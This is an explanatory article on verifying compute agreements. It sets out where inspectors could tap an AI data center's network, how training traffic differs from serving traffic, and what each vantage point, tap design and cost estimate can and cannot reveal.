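# Where inspectors can watch the network of an AI data center, and what cover traffic must fool at each point

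## What inspectors must decide, and the networks they could watch

An AI data center mainly does two kinds of work, training models and serving them. In training, the machines run through a large body of data and, after every batch, adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Serving, also called inference, is running a finished model to answer requests from people or programs. Both jobs run on accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, and the same accelerators can usually do either.

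Some proposals for limiting the risks of advanced AI would restrict training but allow serving. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere put one forward in October 2026, and two of them explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. It would stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years while existing models stayed in use, and chip makers would switch to chips that can only serve. Data centers would still have their existing training-capable chips, so a rule like this also needs a way to check what those chips are doing.

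If an operator (the party that runs the data center) says that a cluster only serves a model to users, inspectors have to judge whether it is in fact training one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, lists six largely independent ways to check such claims, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblower programs. One of the six is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link for someone else to examine. All of this concerns data centers that the inspectors know about. Finding secret ones is a separate problem, which watching a known network does not help solve.

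Inspectors can base their verdict on total chip-hours instead of judging every minute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an approach in which inspectors confirm what most of the chips did, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A pod (a block of servers wired as one unit) of 256 GPUs has 184,320 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If the readings leave 5% of them unexplained, 9,216 GPU-hours could have been used for anything. That is small next to the activity that worries Baker and colleagues, which involves thousands of AI chips for multiple months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would use 2.88 million chip-hours, so about 156 pods would have to pool their unexplained time over the same two months, which would itself require network traffic.

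Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes an operator with the resources of a state who will cheat only if the cheating stays secret. To deter such an operator, the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating, a condition the draft borrows from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. This helps the inspectors, since a secret training run has to stay hidden every day and they need only one convincing detection. But an odd reading might come from a covert run, a hardware fault or a bug in the inspectors' own software. False alarms will wreck the agreement if inspectors treat every odd reading as a breach, and the deterrent weakens if operators can dismiss every one as a malfunction.

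As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no agreement that gives inspectors access to the network of an AI data center. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), but the channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). American companies have made voluntary commitments to the White House, and those listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* concern board committees, external auditors and internal controls. The nearest working practice is probably the one described in TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require cloud companies outside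 the United States to install a tool that confirms which GPUs they have and where those GPUs are, but not what the GPUs compute.

The technical work consists of proposals and a few small prototypes. The developers Ulyssean and Amodo have each built prototype network taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried out bandwidth monitoring on four GPUs for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a July 2026 report from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed still needed years of research and development.

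### From the border router to the accelerator

AI data centers have no single standard network, as Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, but most large ones have the same main parts. These are easiest to understand from the outside in.

The border router sits where outside fiber enters the building. The traffic through it, which engineers call north-south traffic, includes users' requests, the model's answers, diagnostics and administrators' logins. The networks between a data center and its users can be enormously complex, but Cankaya points out that this complexity doesn't matter at the border router, because all traffic has to pass through a few fiber links at the edge of the site. This is true only if the site has no other outside connections.

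The scale-out network sits behind the border and joins servers and racks through switches. In its simple form it has two tiers. Leaf switches each connect a group of servers, and spine switches connect the leaves to one another. A message between distant servers goes up through a leaf, across a spine and down through another leaf, while a message between neighbors may never reach the spine. Each server joins this network through one or more network interface cards (NICs). Traffic between machines inside the building is called east-west traffic, and in an AI cluster it far exceeds north-south traffic. Компьютерное Обозрение's *Фабрики AI замість серверних шаф. Кейс Vultr*, a Ukrainian trade article about one cloud company's purchase, puts east-west traffic at over 95% of the load. That figure comes from coverage of a vendor's project, so it is only a rough indication.

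On the far side of the NIC, the accelerators have their own scale-up network, made of very fast links, often copper, that join them within a server or a rack. Nvidia's version is NVLink. The rack described in the same Ukrainian article connects 72 GPUs over a copper NVLink fabric with a total capacity of 130 terabytes a second, or about 1.8 terabytes a second for each GPU. That is on the order of ten times what one of the 800-gigabit Ethernet ports between such racks can carry. The cable material matters to an inspector because a simple splitter can divide the light in an optical fiber but not the signal in a copper cable. Copper is the cheap choice for distances of up to 3 to 5 meters, and longer links need fiber.

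Besides the compute network described so far, many sites have a storage network, which servers use to read training data, load model weights (the trained parameters) and save checkpoints (snapshots of a model partway through training). An in-band network, usually ordinary Ethernet, carries job-scheduling traffic, training scripts and users' prompts. An out-of-band management network lets administrators start, reset and monitor machines even when the main software is down. Some operators keep these networks physically apart, and others run two of them through shared switches. Cankaya thinks separation makes the inspectors' work easier because they have fewer paths to cover and because a cable's position is better evidence of where data goes than the addresses in a packet's header.

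Each of these places is a possible vantage point, where inspectors can measure traffic or its effects. What they could learn there depends on the traffic that training and serving send through it.

### What training sends and what serving sends

A frontier model is too large for one accelerator, so both jobs spread it over many. Engineers have four common ways of dividing the work, and they usually combine several:

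- Tensor parallelism cuts up the individual matrices inside a model. Each accelerator multiplies its own slice, and the group then combines the partial results. This happens at every layer, so engineers tend to keep it on the fast scale-up links.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of accelerators a run of consecutive layers. The intermediate results, or activations, pass from one group to the next.
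- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token (a word or a piece of one) goes through only a few of many sub-networks. Different accelerators hold different sub-networks, and activations travel to the chosen ones and back.
- Data parallelism makes full copies of the model and gives each copy a different share of the data.

Training and serving both use tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism to split a single copy of the model across a group of accelerators. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the size of such a group at dozens or low hundreds of accelerators. Heavy traffic inside one group is weak evidence of training, because an honest operator who serves a large model also produces it.

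The difference is in the traffic between copies of the model. In training, each copy processes its share of the batch and computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's errors. The gradients differ because the copies worked on different data, but every copy must make the same change for the copies to stay identical. So at the end of every step they perform an all-reduce, an exchange that gives each copy the average gradient. If N copies hold the gradients g₁ to g_N, that average is (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N. In the common ring method, each copy sends 2(N−1)/N times the size of the gradient, which equals the gradient's size for two copies and approaches twice that as N grows.

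Serving also runs many copies of a model, but these copies can run in complete isolation because a copy answering one user doesn't need the results of a copy answering another. Each copy receives requests and sends back tokens.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the gap with DeepSeek-R1, a model of 671 billion parameters. In a 16-bit format each number in the gradient takes two bytes, so one copy has about 1.34 terabytes to exchange per step. They assume a step of 10 seconds and count the data that the copy both sends and receives, which gives roughly 270 gigabytes a second. For serving, they take 72 GPUs that each process 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes a token:

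72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 million bytes a second, or about 1.4 MB/s.

Rounded to powers of ten, training needs 100 gigabytes a second and serving needs one megabyte a second, a ratio of 100,000 to 1. If the same 72 GPUs held the training copy, each would send about 1.9 gigabytes a second on average, compared with 20 kilobytes a second for serving.

These figures are rough, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge, but most of the obvious errors would matter little against a gap of five orders of magnitude. A step might take 30 seconds, for example, or the GPUs might manage only a few thousand tokens a second each. Synchronizing less often narrows the gap more. In DiLoCo, a training method from Douillard and colleagues, each copy trains alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. Exchanging once every 100 steps cuts the average to about 2.7 gigabytes a second, still nearly 2,000 times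 the serving figure.

The serving figure is probably the weaker one, because it counts only the tokens themselves. When a model reads a prompt, it computes vectors for each token at each layer and uses them while it writes the answer. Serving software stores these vectors in a key-value cache, which takes up thousands of times more space than the text. Some operators read prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another, so the cache has to cross the network between them. Suppose, for illustration, that the cache needs 20 kilobytes per token. If all 720,000 tokens a second in the example were prompt tokens whose cache had to move, honest serving would send about 14 gigabytes a second, roughly a tenth of the 134 that the training copy sends. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not account for this kind of optimization, so the 100,000-fold gap is a fair estimate for copies that work in isolation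 but a poor one for an operator who splits the job this way.

Loading a model onto its accelerators also causes a short burst of traffic far above the normal serving level, but the weights flow in only one direction. Cache transfers run mostly one way too, from the machines that read the prompt to the machines that write the response. In an all-reduce, by contrast, each copy of the model sends as much data as it receives.

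The large figure applies to pretraining, which changes every parameter of the model, but "training" also covers other methods. Reinforcement learning has a model produce many answers and then adjusts it according to how good they were, so most of the work is essentially serving. LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters, so its gradients are small too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a limit on bandwidth would stop either method. Inspectors must do much more to check compliance with an agreement that also forbids these methods than with one that forbids only large pretraining runs.

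### Padding and cover traffic

These figures all assume that nobody is trying to fool the inspectors. An operator who wants to fool them can add padding or cover traffic. Padding is dummy bytes or packets added to real traffic to change its size or timing. Cover traffic, such as a stream of requests from users who don't exist, is sent only to make one kind of work look like another.

Neither can make a large flow small. Someone who trains in secret and has to send 134 gigabytes a second between copies of the model gains little by sending more, unless the total can pass for something innocent, such as cache transfers. The alternative is to cut the real traffic first, by exchanging gradients less often or keeping them within a smaller group, and accept slower or smaller training. At the border router, the operator would have to fake customer traffic, because a cluster that serves a model has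 customers, while a training run can go for weeks with almost no outside traffic.

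## Mapping the links and finding what each point cannot see

Inspectors start by listing every path that data can take into, out of and around the building, and marking which vantage point covers it. They can begin by counting ports. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the servers on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model. Each has eight GPUs, eight 400-gigabit NICs for the compute network and a ninth for a separate storage network. A pod of 256 GPUs would have 32 of these servers, so inspectors should find 256 compute ports and 32 storage ports, plus slower ones for management, and a cable in any other port needs an explanation.

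The full list of paths is longer than the list of networks:

- Outside fiber leads to the border routers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for a monitoring device at this point, requires the device to intercept every link with the outside world. Backup lines count too.
- The in-band network has its own Ethernet switches. The border covers only the part of its traffic that enters or leaves the building, so commands between two machines inside need a separate point.
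- The out-of-band management network carries little data, but it may have an outside line of its own.
- The storage network needs a point at its switches or at each server's storage NIC.
- The scale-out network offers three places to measure, at the NICs, the leaf switches and the spine switches.
- The scale-up network is within reach only at the accelerators and at the switches that join them.
- Inside a server, GPUs also exchange data with ordinary memory and local drives over a bus called PCIe. Zhao and colleagues report that serving can move tens of gigabytes a second from a server's main memory to a GPU, and none of it has to touch a network.
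- Wireless links and hand-carried drives bypass every network point.

Machines also leak unintended signals, such as radio noise from memory chips and sound from fans. In the published demonstrations that Cankaya surveyed, one of the fastest methods was radio emission from memory, which carried about 1,000 bits a second at 3 meters in a laboratory and about 100 at 7 meters. At 1,000 bits a second, sending the 1.34-terabyte gradient of the DeepSeek-R1 example once would take about 340 years, but a short command could still get through. Cankaya suggests radio jamming and acoustic noise, which would disrupt little in a building that has no legitimate wireless or audio equipment. A deliberately hidden transmitter could be much faster, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves such devices to separate physical monitoring. Inspectors have to search the building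 for them because switch readings will not reveal them.

Cankaya also recommends several taps along the same path where possible, since a disagreement between them can expose traffic that took an unexpected route.

### The nesting rule

Inspectors at the border can see all north-south traffic, but east-west traffic climbs only to the lowest switch that connects the sender and receiver before coming back down. Inspectors who watch every link at one level can therefore see traffic that reaches that level or goes higher, but they miss traffic that turns around below it. Cankaya states this rule for taps, but it also applies to a switch's own counters.

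How much traffic stays below a given switch depends on the wiring. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer in which each leaf switch connects 10 servers of four GPUs. A job on those 40 GPUs can run without sending traffic through a spine switch. In DeepSeek's network, a much larger group of GPUs can do the same. The network has eight parallel networks, or planes, and each of the eight GPUs in a server has its NIC on a different plane. The switches have 64 ports. If half of a leaf's ports face down, and the same 32 servers share a leaf in every plane, those servers can exchange any data without using a spine switch, because NVLink inside each server carries whatever has to change planes. Inspectors at the spine would then be unable to see the traffic among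 these 256 GPUs, which make up a whole pod in the worked examples.

Tensor-parallel traffic usually stays even lower in the network, inside a single server. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) lists the traffic from one training step of two language models, each on 128 GPUs with eight-way tensor parallelism, four-way data parallelism and four pipeline stages. For Llama3-70B, tensor parallelism accounts for 35.8 terabytes, data parallelism for 840 gigabytes and pipeline parallelism for 48 gigabytes. For GPT3-175B, the figures are 68.8 terabytes, 2.1 terabytes and 72 gigabytes. The tensor-parallel traffic stays on NVLink, so only about 2.4% of the bytes for Llama3-70B and 3.1% for GPT3-175B reach a switch in the scale-out network.

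That small remainder is the part useful to inspectors. Zabreyko and colleagues report that data-parallel traffic, the exchange between copies of the model, is 7.5 times the pipeline traffic for Llama and 29.4 times for GPT-3. Their table matches the GPT-3 ratio but gives 17.5 for Llama (840 divided by 48), so the 7.5 is probably a mistake. With any of these ratios, data-parallel traffic makes up at least 88% of what the switches carry. Inspectors lose little by missing the tensor-parallel traffic, since honest serving produces it too, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that bandwidth inside servers is a useful way to tell training from serving.

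The share of traffic that goes from the leaves to the spines also depends on where the operator places the job. In a ring all-reduce, each machine passes data to the next one around a ring. When the ring spans several racks, each rack has one flow going out and one coming in, however many of the ring's machines it holds. Suppose 16 copies of a model sit in two racks, eight in each. Only two of the ring's 16 hops run between the racks, so inspectors at the spine would record an eighth of the bytes that the copies send. If all 16 copies sat under one leaf, the inspectors would record none of those bytes.

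An honest operator has good reason to place jobs compactly and keep their traffic in the lower levels of the network. Zabreyko and colleagues built their system to move jobs into as few racks as possible purely to relieve congestion, and they found that scattered placement raised the load on the network to 4.85 times that of the best placement. Inspectors therefore can't treat a quiet spine as a sign of concealment or as proof of serving.

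### Racks and pods that can contain a whole job

The blind spot grows with the scale-up network. Raffi and colleagues tested an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays and 18 switch chips in nine more trays. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip, so traffic between any two GPUs can stay inside the rack. The links are copper, so a simple optical splitter won't work on them. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

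For now, the rack's size limits what an operator could hide in it. It has under 4% as many chips as the 2,000-chip run considered earlier, although newer chips do more work per hour. An operator who needed many racks would have to send gradients between them, over links that inspectors can watch. But a fine-tuning job or a smaller model could fit inside one rack and leave no trace at any switch outside it. Cankaya expects the problem to get worse with NVL576, a larger copper system on Nvidia's roadmap, and thinks that one such rack could pretrain a model of today's frontier class. The traffic inside that rack would clearly be hidden from inspectors outside it, but it is less certain that one rack could finish the pretraining in a useful time.

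Other makers already join far more chips in this way. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 puts 384 accelerators on one scale-up network (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*). *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes TPU 8t, a training version of Google's in-house accelerator, with 9,600 chips in a single superpod. The chips in a superpod are connected by their own interconnect, and a separate network called Virgo joins the superpods.

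Inspectors who watched only the links between superpods could therefore miss an entire frontier training run, as Cankaya points out for TPU pods of over 9,000 chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs, about a fifth as many chips as a superpod holds. The largest runs would still show up because they span many superpods. Google says that Virgo can link over 134,000 TPU 8t chips and that training can extend beyond that. But an agreement that limits training on a few thousand chips can't rely on Virgo traffic to reveal that training.

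The superpod's racks also connect to a third network, Jupiter, through which they reach storage and other computing services. Data and saved models must still enter and leave the pod, so inspectors would have to rely on measurements at the border and on the storage network, or find a way to measure inside the pod.

### Heavy traffic from honest serving

Moving closer to the chips would close these gaps, but it would also put inspectors among flows that serving and training share. Some of these flows arise because different machines process prompts (prefill) and generate answers (decoding). According to DeepSeek's figures, which Cankaya quotes, one prefill unit spans four servers and one decoding unit spans 18. At eight GPUs per server, that is 32 GPUs for prefill and 144 for decoding.

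Zhao and colleagues give the size of the key-value cache that passes between the two groups as about 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, three and a half times the 20 kilobytes assumed in the earlier illustration. It would be 327 kilobytes for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for LLaMA-3.1 405B. Cankaya scales DeepSeek's arrangement to a pod of 256 GPUs, with six servers on prefill and 26 on decoding. Each prefill server handles about 73,700 tokens a second, so the cache traffic comes to

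6 × 73,700 × 70 kilobytes ≈ 31 gigabytes a second.

This is near the top of the likely range because DeepSeek's throughput includes prompt text it had already processed, and the cache for that text may come from storage instead.

Expert parallelism sends much more. At each layer, DeepSeek's software sends a token's vector of about 7,000 numbers to nine experts and gets nine results back, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Over the model's 61 layers that makes

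(1 + 2) × 9 × 7,000 × 61 ≈ 11.5 million bytes for every token.

A decoding server generates about 14,800 tokens a second, which implies roughly 170 gigabytes of traffic a second for the server, or 21 for each GPU. In the training example, each GPU sent an average of 1.9 gigabytes a second to keep the copies of the model synchronized. Honest decoding could therefore put over ten times as much traffic on a NIC as the gradient exchange that inspectors are looking for. The estimate is rough because it treats all layers alike and ignores that some experts sit on the token's own GPU, but the effect of these simplifications is too small to reverse the comparison.

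All of this traffic goes through the NICs, even though faster NVLink connections exist inside each server. Zhao and colleagues explain that moving data over NVLink in their system occupies parts of the GPU that could be computing, so they use only the NICs for serving. In training, they use both the NICs and NVLink. Each token goes to at most four servers, crosses the scale-out network once per server, and then travels over NVLink to the right GPUs.

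Others besides DeepSeek also serve models this way. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that the developers of the serving software SGLang ran the same model on 12 servers of eight GPUs each, with separate prefill and decoding. The research firm SemiAnalysis now includes this style of serving in a public benchmark that covers several generations of Nvidia and AMD hardware. Inspectors following a rule that assumed little traffic between serving machines would soon accuse honest operators.

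Expert parallelism also limits how far the MonkeyTree shares apply. Both models in that comparison are dense, meaning every token uses every parameter, and keep their heaviest traffic inside the server. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 without tensor parallelism and with its experts spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. That training put expert traffic on the switches alongside the gradients, so a mixture-of-experts model keeps the leaf switches busy in both jobs.

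The same model's traffic can also take different paths on other hardware. Zuo and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix384 with prefill, decoding and cached data in separate pools, and with experts spread up to 320 ways. The expert traffic there runs over the scale-up network, so inspectors at the leaf switches would miss flows that they would record in DeepSeek's own data center. Inspectors therefore need a new map before they can use a baseline from one kind of cluster on another.

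Training and serving traffic differ more at the spine. A prefill unit and a decoding unit together fill 22 servers, which fit within the 32 that share leaves in the wiring described above. An honest operator could therefore keep nearly all of this serving traffic below the spine, while a training run spread across many pods would have to send gradients over it. Serving traffic can also cross the spine, such as when a pod fetches a cache from a distant machine, so the contrast depends on how the operator lays out its service.

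### What the storage network reveals

Model loads, dataset reads and checkpoints all cross the storage network, so its traffic is evidence about where a model and its data came from, as Cankaya points out. Serving loads a finished model's weights and may load the same ones many times, while training reads a dataset and repeatedly writes new weights.

The quantity of data is a poor guide, because serving also uses storage heavily. DeepSeek's *open infra index*, an overview of the company's published software, describes a file system that handles dataset loading, checkpoints and cache lookups for serving. The lookups alone can peak at over 40 gibibytes a second per server, close to the limit of the server's storage NIC. Cankaya puts the average at about 3 gigabytes a second per server, which would be 96 gigabytes a second for a pod of 32 servers.

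A checkpoint could go unnoticed in the pod's normal storage traffic. Suppose a covert run takes 10 seconds per step and saves 1.34 terabytes of weights every 100 steps. That averages 1.34 gigabytes a second, a little over 1% of the normal traffic. A full checkpoint also includes the optimizer's running statistics and may be several times larger, but it would still be a small part of the total. Reading text for training adds even less, at a few bytes per token. Reading video and images can add enough traffic to be noticeable, and Google designed TPU 8t to draw on datasets of a hundred petabytes.

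Inspectors would do better to look at which way data moves and which files it belongs to than at whether the storage network is busy. A large write that recurs at the same size, with new contents each time, is hard to explain as serving. Cached prompts also produce new writes, so inspectors need some way to tell the files apart, such as a fingerprint of their contents. They could then check whether each file matches a declared model or dataset.

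Even a perfect record of the storage network would miss some activity. Cankaya notes that it can expose an undeclared model when machines load it, but not secret extra use of a declared one. Checkpoints can also stay in memory or on drives inside the servers. The MonkeyTree system, for legitimate reasons, copies a job's saved state from one machine's memory to another's over the compute network, bypassing storage. Google's TPU 8t can read from storage directly into the accelerator's memory without involving the server's main processor. Monitoring software on that processor could miss the transfer, but a monitoring point on the storage link would still record it.

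### Visibility at each vantage point

The table below assumes eight-GPU servers and a storage network separate from the compute network. Each row also assumes that inspectors watch every link or chip of that kind. "Visible" means that the traffic passes the point, whether or not inspectors could recognize it.

| Vantage point | Visible in training | Visible in serving | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
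| Border | Outside logins and commands, incoming datasets, models sent out | Users' requests and the model's answers | All traffic that stays in the building |
| Storage | Dataset reads, checkpoint writes and reloads | Model loads, cache reads and writes | Gradients, activations, and checkpoints kept in memory or on local drives |
| Spine | Gradient exchange and other flows between servers under different leaves | Cache transfers and expert traffic between servers under different leaves | Everything between servers that share a leaf |
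| Leaf | Gradient, pipeline and expert traffic between servers | Cache transfers and expert traffic between servers | Traffic over NVLink or PCIe inside a server |
| NIC | The same flows as at the leaf, tied to a particular server or GPU | The same flows as at the leaf, tied to a particular server or GPU | Traffic over NVLink, and transfers between a GPU and its own server's memory |
| Accelerator | Tensor-parallel traffic, gradients as they leave the chip, and the chip's own activity | Tensor-parallel and expert traffic, cache transfers, and the chip's own activity | Who sent a request, and where the results finally go |

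What inspectors can see at each point depends on the hardware. In an NVL72 rack, inspectors at the leaf switches and NICs can't see what the 72 GPUs send one another over NVLink. In a TPU 8t superpod, a training run on up to 9,600 chips can leave the three middle rows of the table blank, so inspectors could watch it only at the border, the storage network and the accelerators themselves.

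## Securing readings that the operator cannot alter

Suppose inspectors receive a record showing that the links between a pod's leaf and spine switches carried an average of 20 megabytes a second yesterday. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, a training copy of the model sends 134 gigabytes a second to the other copies, so the record would be good evidence that no such training traffic crossed those links. The strength of that evidence depends on who produced the record. A record from the operator's own monitoring system is a claim by the party under inspection. But if the inspectors built the measuring device and attached it to the cables themselves, the operator could falsify the record only by tampering with the device or sending the traffic another way.

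### Four sources for the same reading

The operator's own software is the easiest source of readings. Switches and NICs already count the bytes and packets at each port, and operators collect these counts to find faults, so inspectors could have readings from every port without installing anything. But the operator runs both the switches and the database that stores the counts, and can change a number anywhere between the port and the inspectors. Comparing the counts from the two ends of each cable helps only a little, because an operator who controls both ends can alter both counts. The records become more useful once inspectors have some independent readings, because if the operator's log disagrees with a tap on even a few links, inspectors have reason to doubt the rest of the log.

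A hardware vendor could instead build chips that sign every counter reading with a secret key, unique to each chip, that the chip's owner can't read. Anyone with the matching public key could then check that nobody had changed the reading afterward. Inspectors would no longer have to trust the operator's software, but they would have to trust the chip, because a valid signature shows which chip issued a reading but not whether the chip counted correctly.

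Baker and colleagues think that security features inside AI chips offer the most transparency of the methods they compare, but they also list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems, and some existing chips might need replacing. Cankaya doubts that states would rely on commercial vendors to withstand foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. He cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Because the circuitry and layout stayed the same, even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and, in his account, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Protected counters on accelerators would be hard to trust for the same reasons.

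With port mirroring, a switch copies the packets on chosen ports to a spare port, where inspectors attach their own recorder. The operator can't access the recorder but still controls the switch settings that determine which packets are copied. If the operator left one flow out, the recording would have no visible gap. Mirroring also loses packets when the operator is honest, since one 400-gigabit spare port can't carry copies from ten busy 400-gigabit ports, so a cheating operator could blame missing traffic on an overloaded port.

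A tap on the cable gives inspectors a reading that does not depend on the switch's settings. Siemon, a cabling manufacturer, says passive taps typically sit on the links between switches, including those to the spine. The inspectors still have to trust that the cable is the only path and that nobody has interfered with the tap, but they can guard and examine cables and small devices far more easily than a switch's software. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which devices they handle and how the taps are wired, plus occasional inspections of randomly chosen components.

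### How a passive tap works

A passive tap uses a splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibers fused so that some light crosses from one to the other. Most of the light continues to its destination along the live leg. The rest goes down the monitor leg to the inspectors' receiver, which turns it back into bits. A small processor then separates packet headers from contents and records the sizes, or computes a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone with the same data can recompute. The splitter adds no meaningful delay, and because it needs no power, traffic keeps flowing if the inspectors' electronics fail.

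The Fiber Optic Association's guide *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* explains that light can usually pass through a splitter in both directions. An isolator, which lets light through only one way, can keep the inspectors' equipment from sending light back into the operator's fiber.

The main difficulty is that the tap takes light from a link with little to spare. Engineers measure the loss in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which a loss of 3 decibels halves the power and a loss of 10 leaves a tenth. Cankaya works through a 90/10 splitter, which passes 90% of the light to the live leg and diverts 10% to the monitor. The split costs the live leg

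−10 × log₁₀(0.9) ≈ 0.46 decibels.

Diverting a tenth of the light to the monitor weakens the main signal by about 0.46 decibels. Two splices add about 0.05 decibels of loss each, and imperfections in a good splitter add up to 0.2, for a total of at most about 0.76. The monitor's share is 10 decibels weaker than the original signal. A typical 400-gigabit transmitter puts out 0 to +3 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) on each lane, or about 1 to 2 milliwatts. The monitor receives about −10 to −7 dBm per lane, or 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts, slightly less after the splices and other losses.

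The live link still works if the tap and its other losses together stay within its limit. Standard cabling with patch panels has four connectors that lose about 0.35 decibels each, and 100 meters of single-mode fiber loses another 0.04. The tap brings the total to 2.2 decibels. One common type of 400-gigabit link allows 2.7 decibels when its connectors reflect more light than they should, which leaves a margin of half a decibel.

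That is enough in theory, but actual links vary. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centers in which the weakest links received far less light than most, and he expects even half a decibel of extra loss to raise the failure rate measurably across a large fleet. One brief interruption can disrupt a training job across many GPUs. A 95/5 splitter weakens the live signal by only 0.22 decibels, before splices and other losses, but it leaves the monitor with −13 to −10 dBm.

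The monitor's receiver must also be sensitive enough to read the tapped signal. In 2024, researchers demonstrated one that could read a signal of −9.7 dBm at roughly the speed of today's 400-gigabit lanes. With a 90/10 splitter, the signal would be between 0.3 decibels too weak and 2.7 decibels stronger than necessary. More sensitive detectors, already in production for long-distance links, work down to −12.1 dBm and would close the gap. Passive taps get harder to build as operators move to faster links. At twice the lane speed, the best result Cankaya found for a simple receiver was −4.8 dBm, so the signal would be 2.2 to 5.2 decibels too weak and the monitor would probably need an amplifier.

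The common commercial taps don't solve this problem. According to the trade magazine Mission Critical, they divert 30% or 50% of the light, with a loss of 1.8 to 4.5 decibels. An even split loses 3 decibels, more than the 2.7 available in the example. Many fast links also spread their data across several parallel fibers, so inspectors would have to tap each fiber and recombine the data, which Cankaya lists as an unresolved problem.

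### Links that resist a splitter

Short links inside a pod often use multimode fiber. Its glass core is about 50 micrometers wide, compared with 9 for single-mode fiber, so light can take many paths through it. Parts of a pulse that take different paths arrive at slightly different times, which limits the link's length and speed, but operators can use cheaper lasers. Cankaya finds that these links can tolerate only a 95/5 splitter, which diverts 5% of the light for inspection, and only if the cable runs directly between devices without patch panels. That 5% is too weak to read, and no suitable amplifier exists at the wavelength that multimode links use. Replacing the fiber and the transceivers (the modules that send and receive the light) with single-mode versions would solve this. The industry is already moving to single-mode links for other reasons, so the problem may shrink.

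Google's modern TPU pods use bidirectional optics, which send light of one wavelength both ways along a single fiber. A circulator at each end separates the two directions but loses a good deal of light. Optical switches between the chips lose much of the rest, leaving little for a splitter. Using a separate fiber for each direction would double the number of optical switch ports needed, unless faster transceivers made up the difference.

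Copper cables are harder still to tap, because the signal in a fast one can lose up to 45 decibels, leaving about one part in 30,000 of its power, and the receiver needs elaborate processing to recover the bits. A tap would have to do the same processing and then send the signal on. One option is a retimer, a chip that regenerates the signal partway along a cable and could copy the recovered bits to a monitor. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each and don't give outsiders access to the bits. The other option is a switch chip with a built-in copying circuit, such as a modified version of the chips that join GPUs over NVLink. It would add no delay to the traffic, but only the vendor could make it, so the inspectors would again depend on the vendor's chip. Cankaya expects either approach to be costly and to need at least a year before manufacturing could begin.

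### Active taps

An active tap sits in the path of the traffic. It receives all the light, converts it into electrical bits, records or fingerprints the data, and sends the data on with its own laser. Because it retransmits all the traffic, the tap can also even out the gaps between packets and rewrite unused header fields, either of which could otherwise carry a hidden message. Engineers call a device that does this an active warden.

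Active taps suit the border better than the compute network because they add a small delay. Users of a language model already wait 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token, so they wouldn't notice it, but accelerators in a training job may be waiting for one another's results. A broken active tap also cuts the link. Cankaya estimates that a pod producing 50 billion tokens a day at $2 per million earns $100,000 a day, so operators will want taps at least as reliable as the rest of their network.

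Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse runs 60 devices that tap, timestamp and record traffic on its network in Frankfurt, under rules that require evidence fit for legal audits. This is a good precedent for speed and reliability but a weaker one for security, because the exchange runs its own building and has good reason to protect its taps from tampering. A cheating operator would control the building around the inspectors' taps and might have help from a state's intelligence services.

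### What the taps would cost

Cankaya's estimates from April 2026 are shares of the total cost of a data center, including its buildings and power supply:

| Place | Estimated share | Hardware in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Border | Under 0.01% | Active taps and processors |
| Storage network | 0.3–0.5% in the main text, 0.6–0.75% in an appendix | Splitters, receivers and processors that fingerprint all the traffic |
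| Optical compute network | 0.2–1.5%, depending on the level | Splitters on every link, processors for a random sample of links and, where needed, new transceivers |

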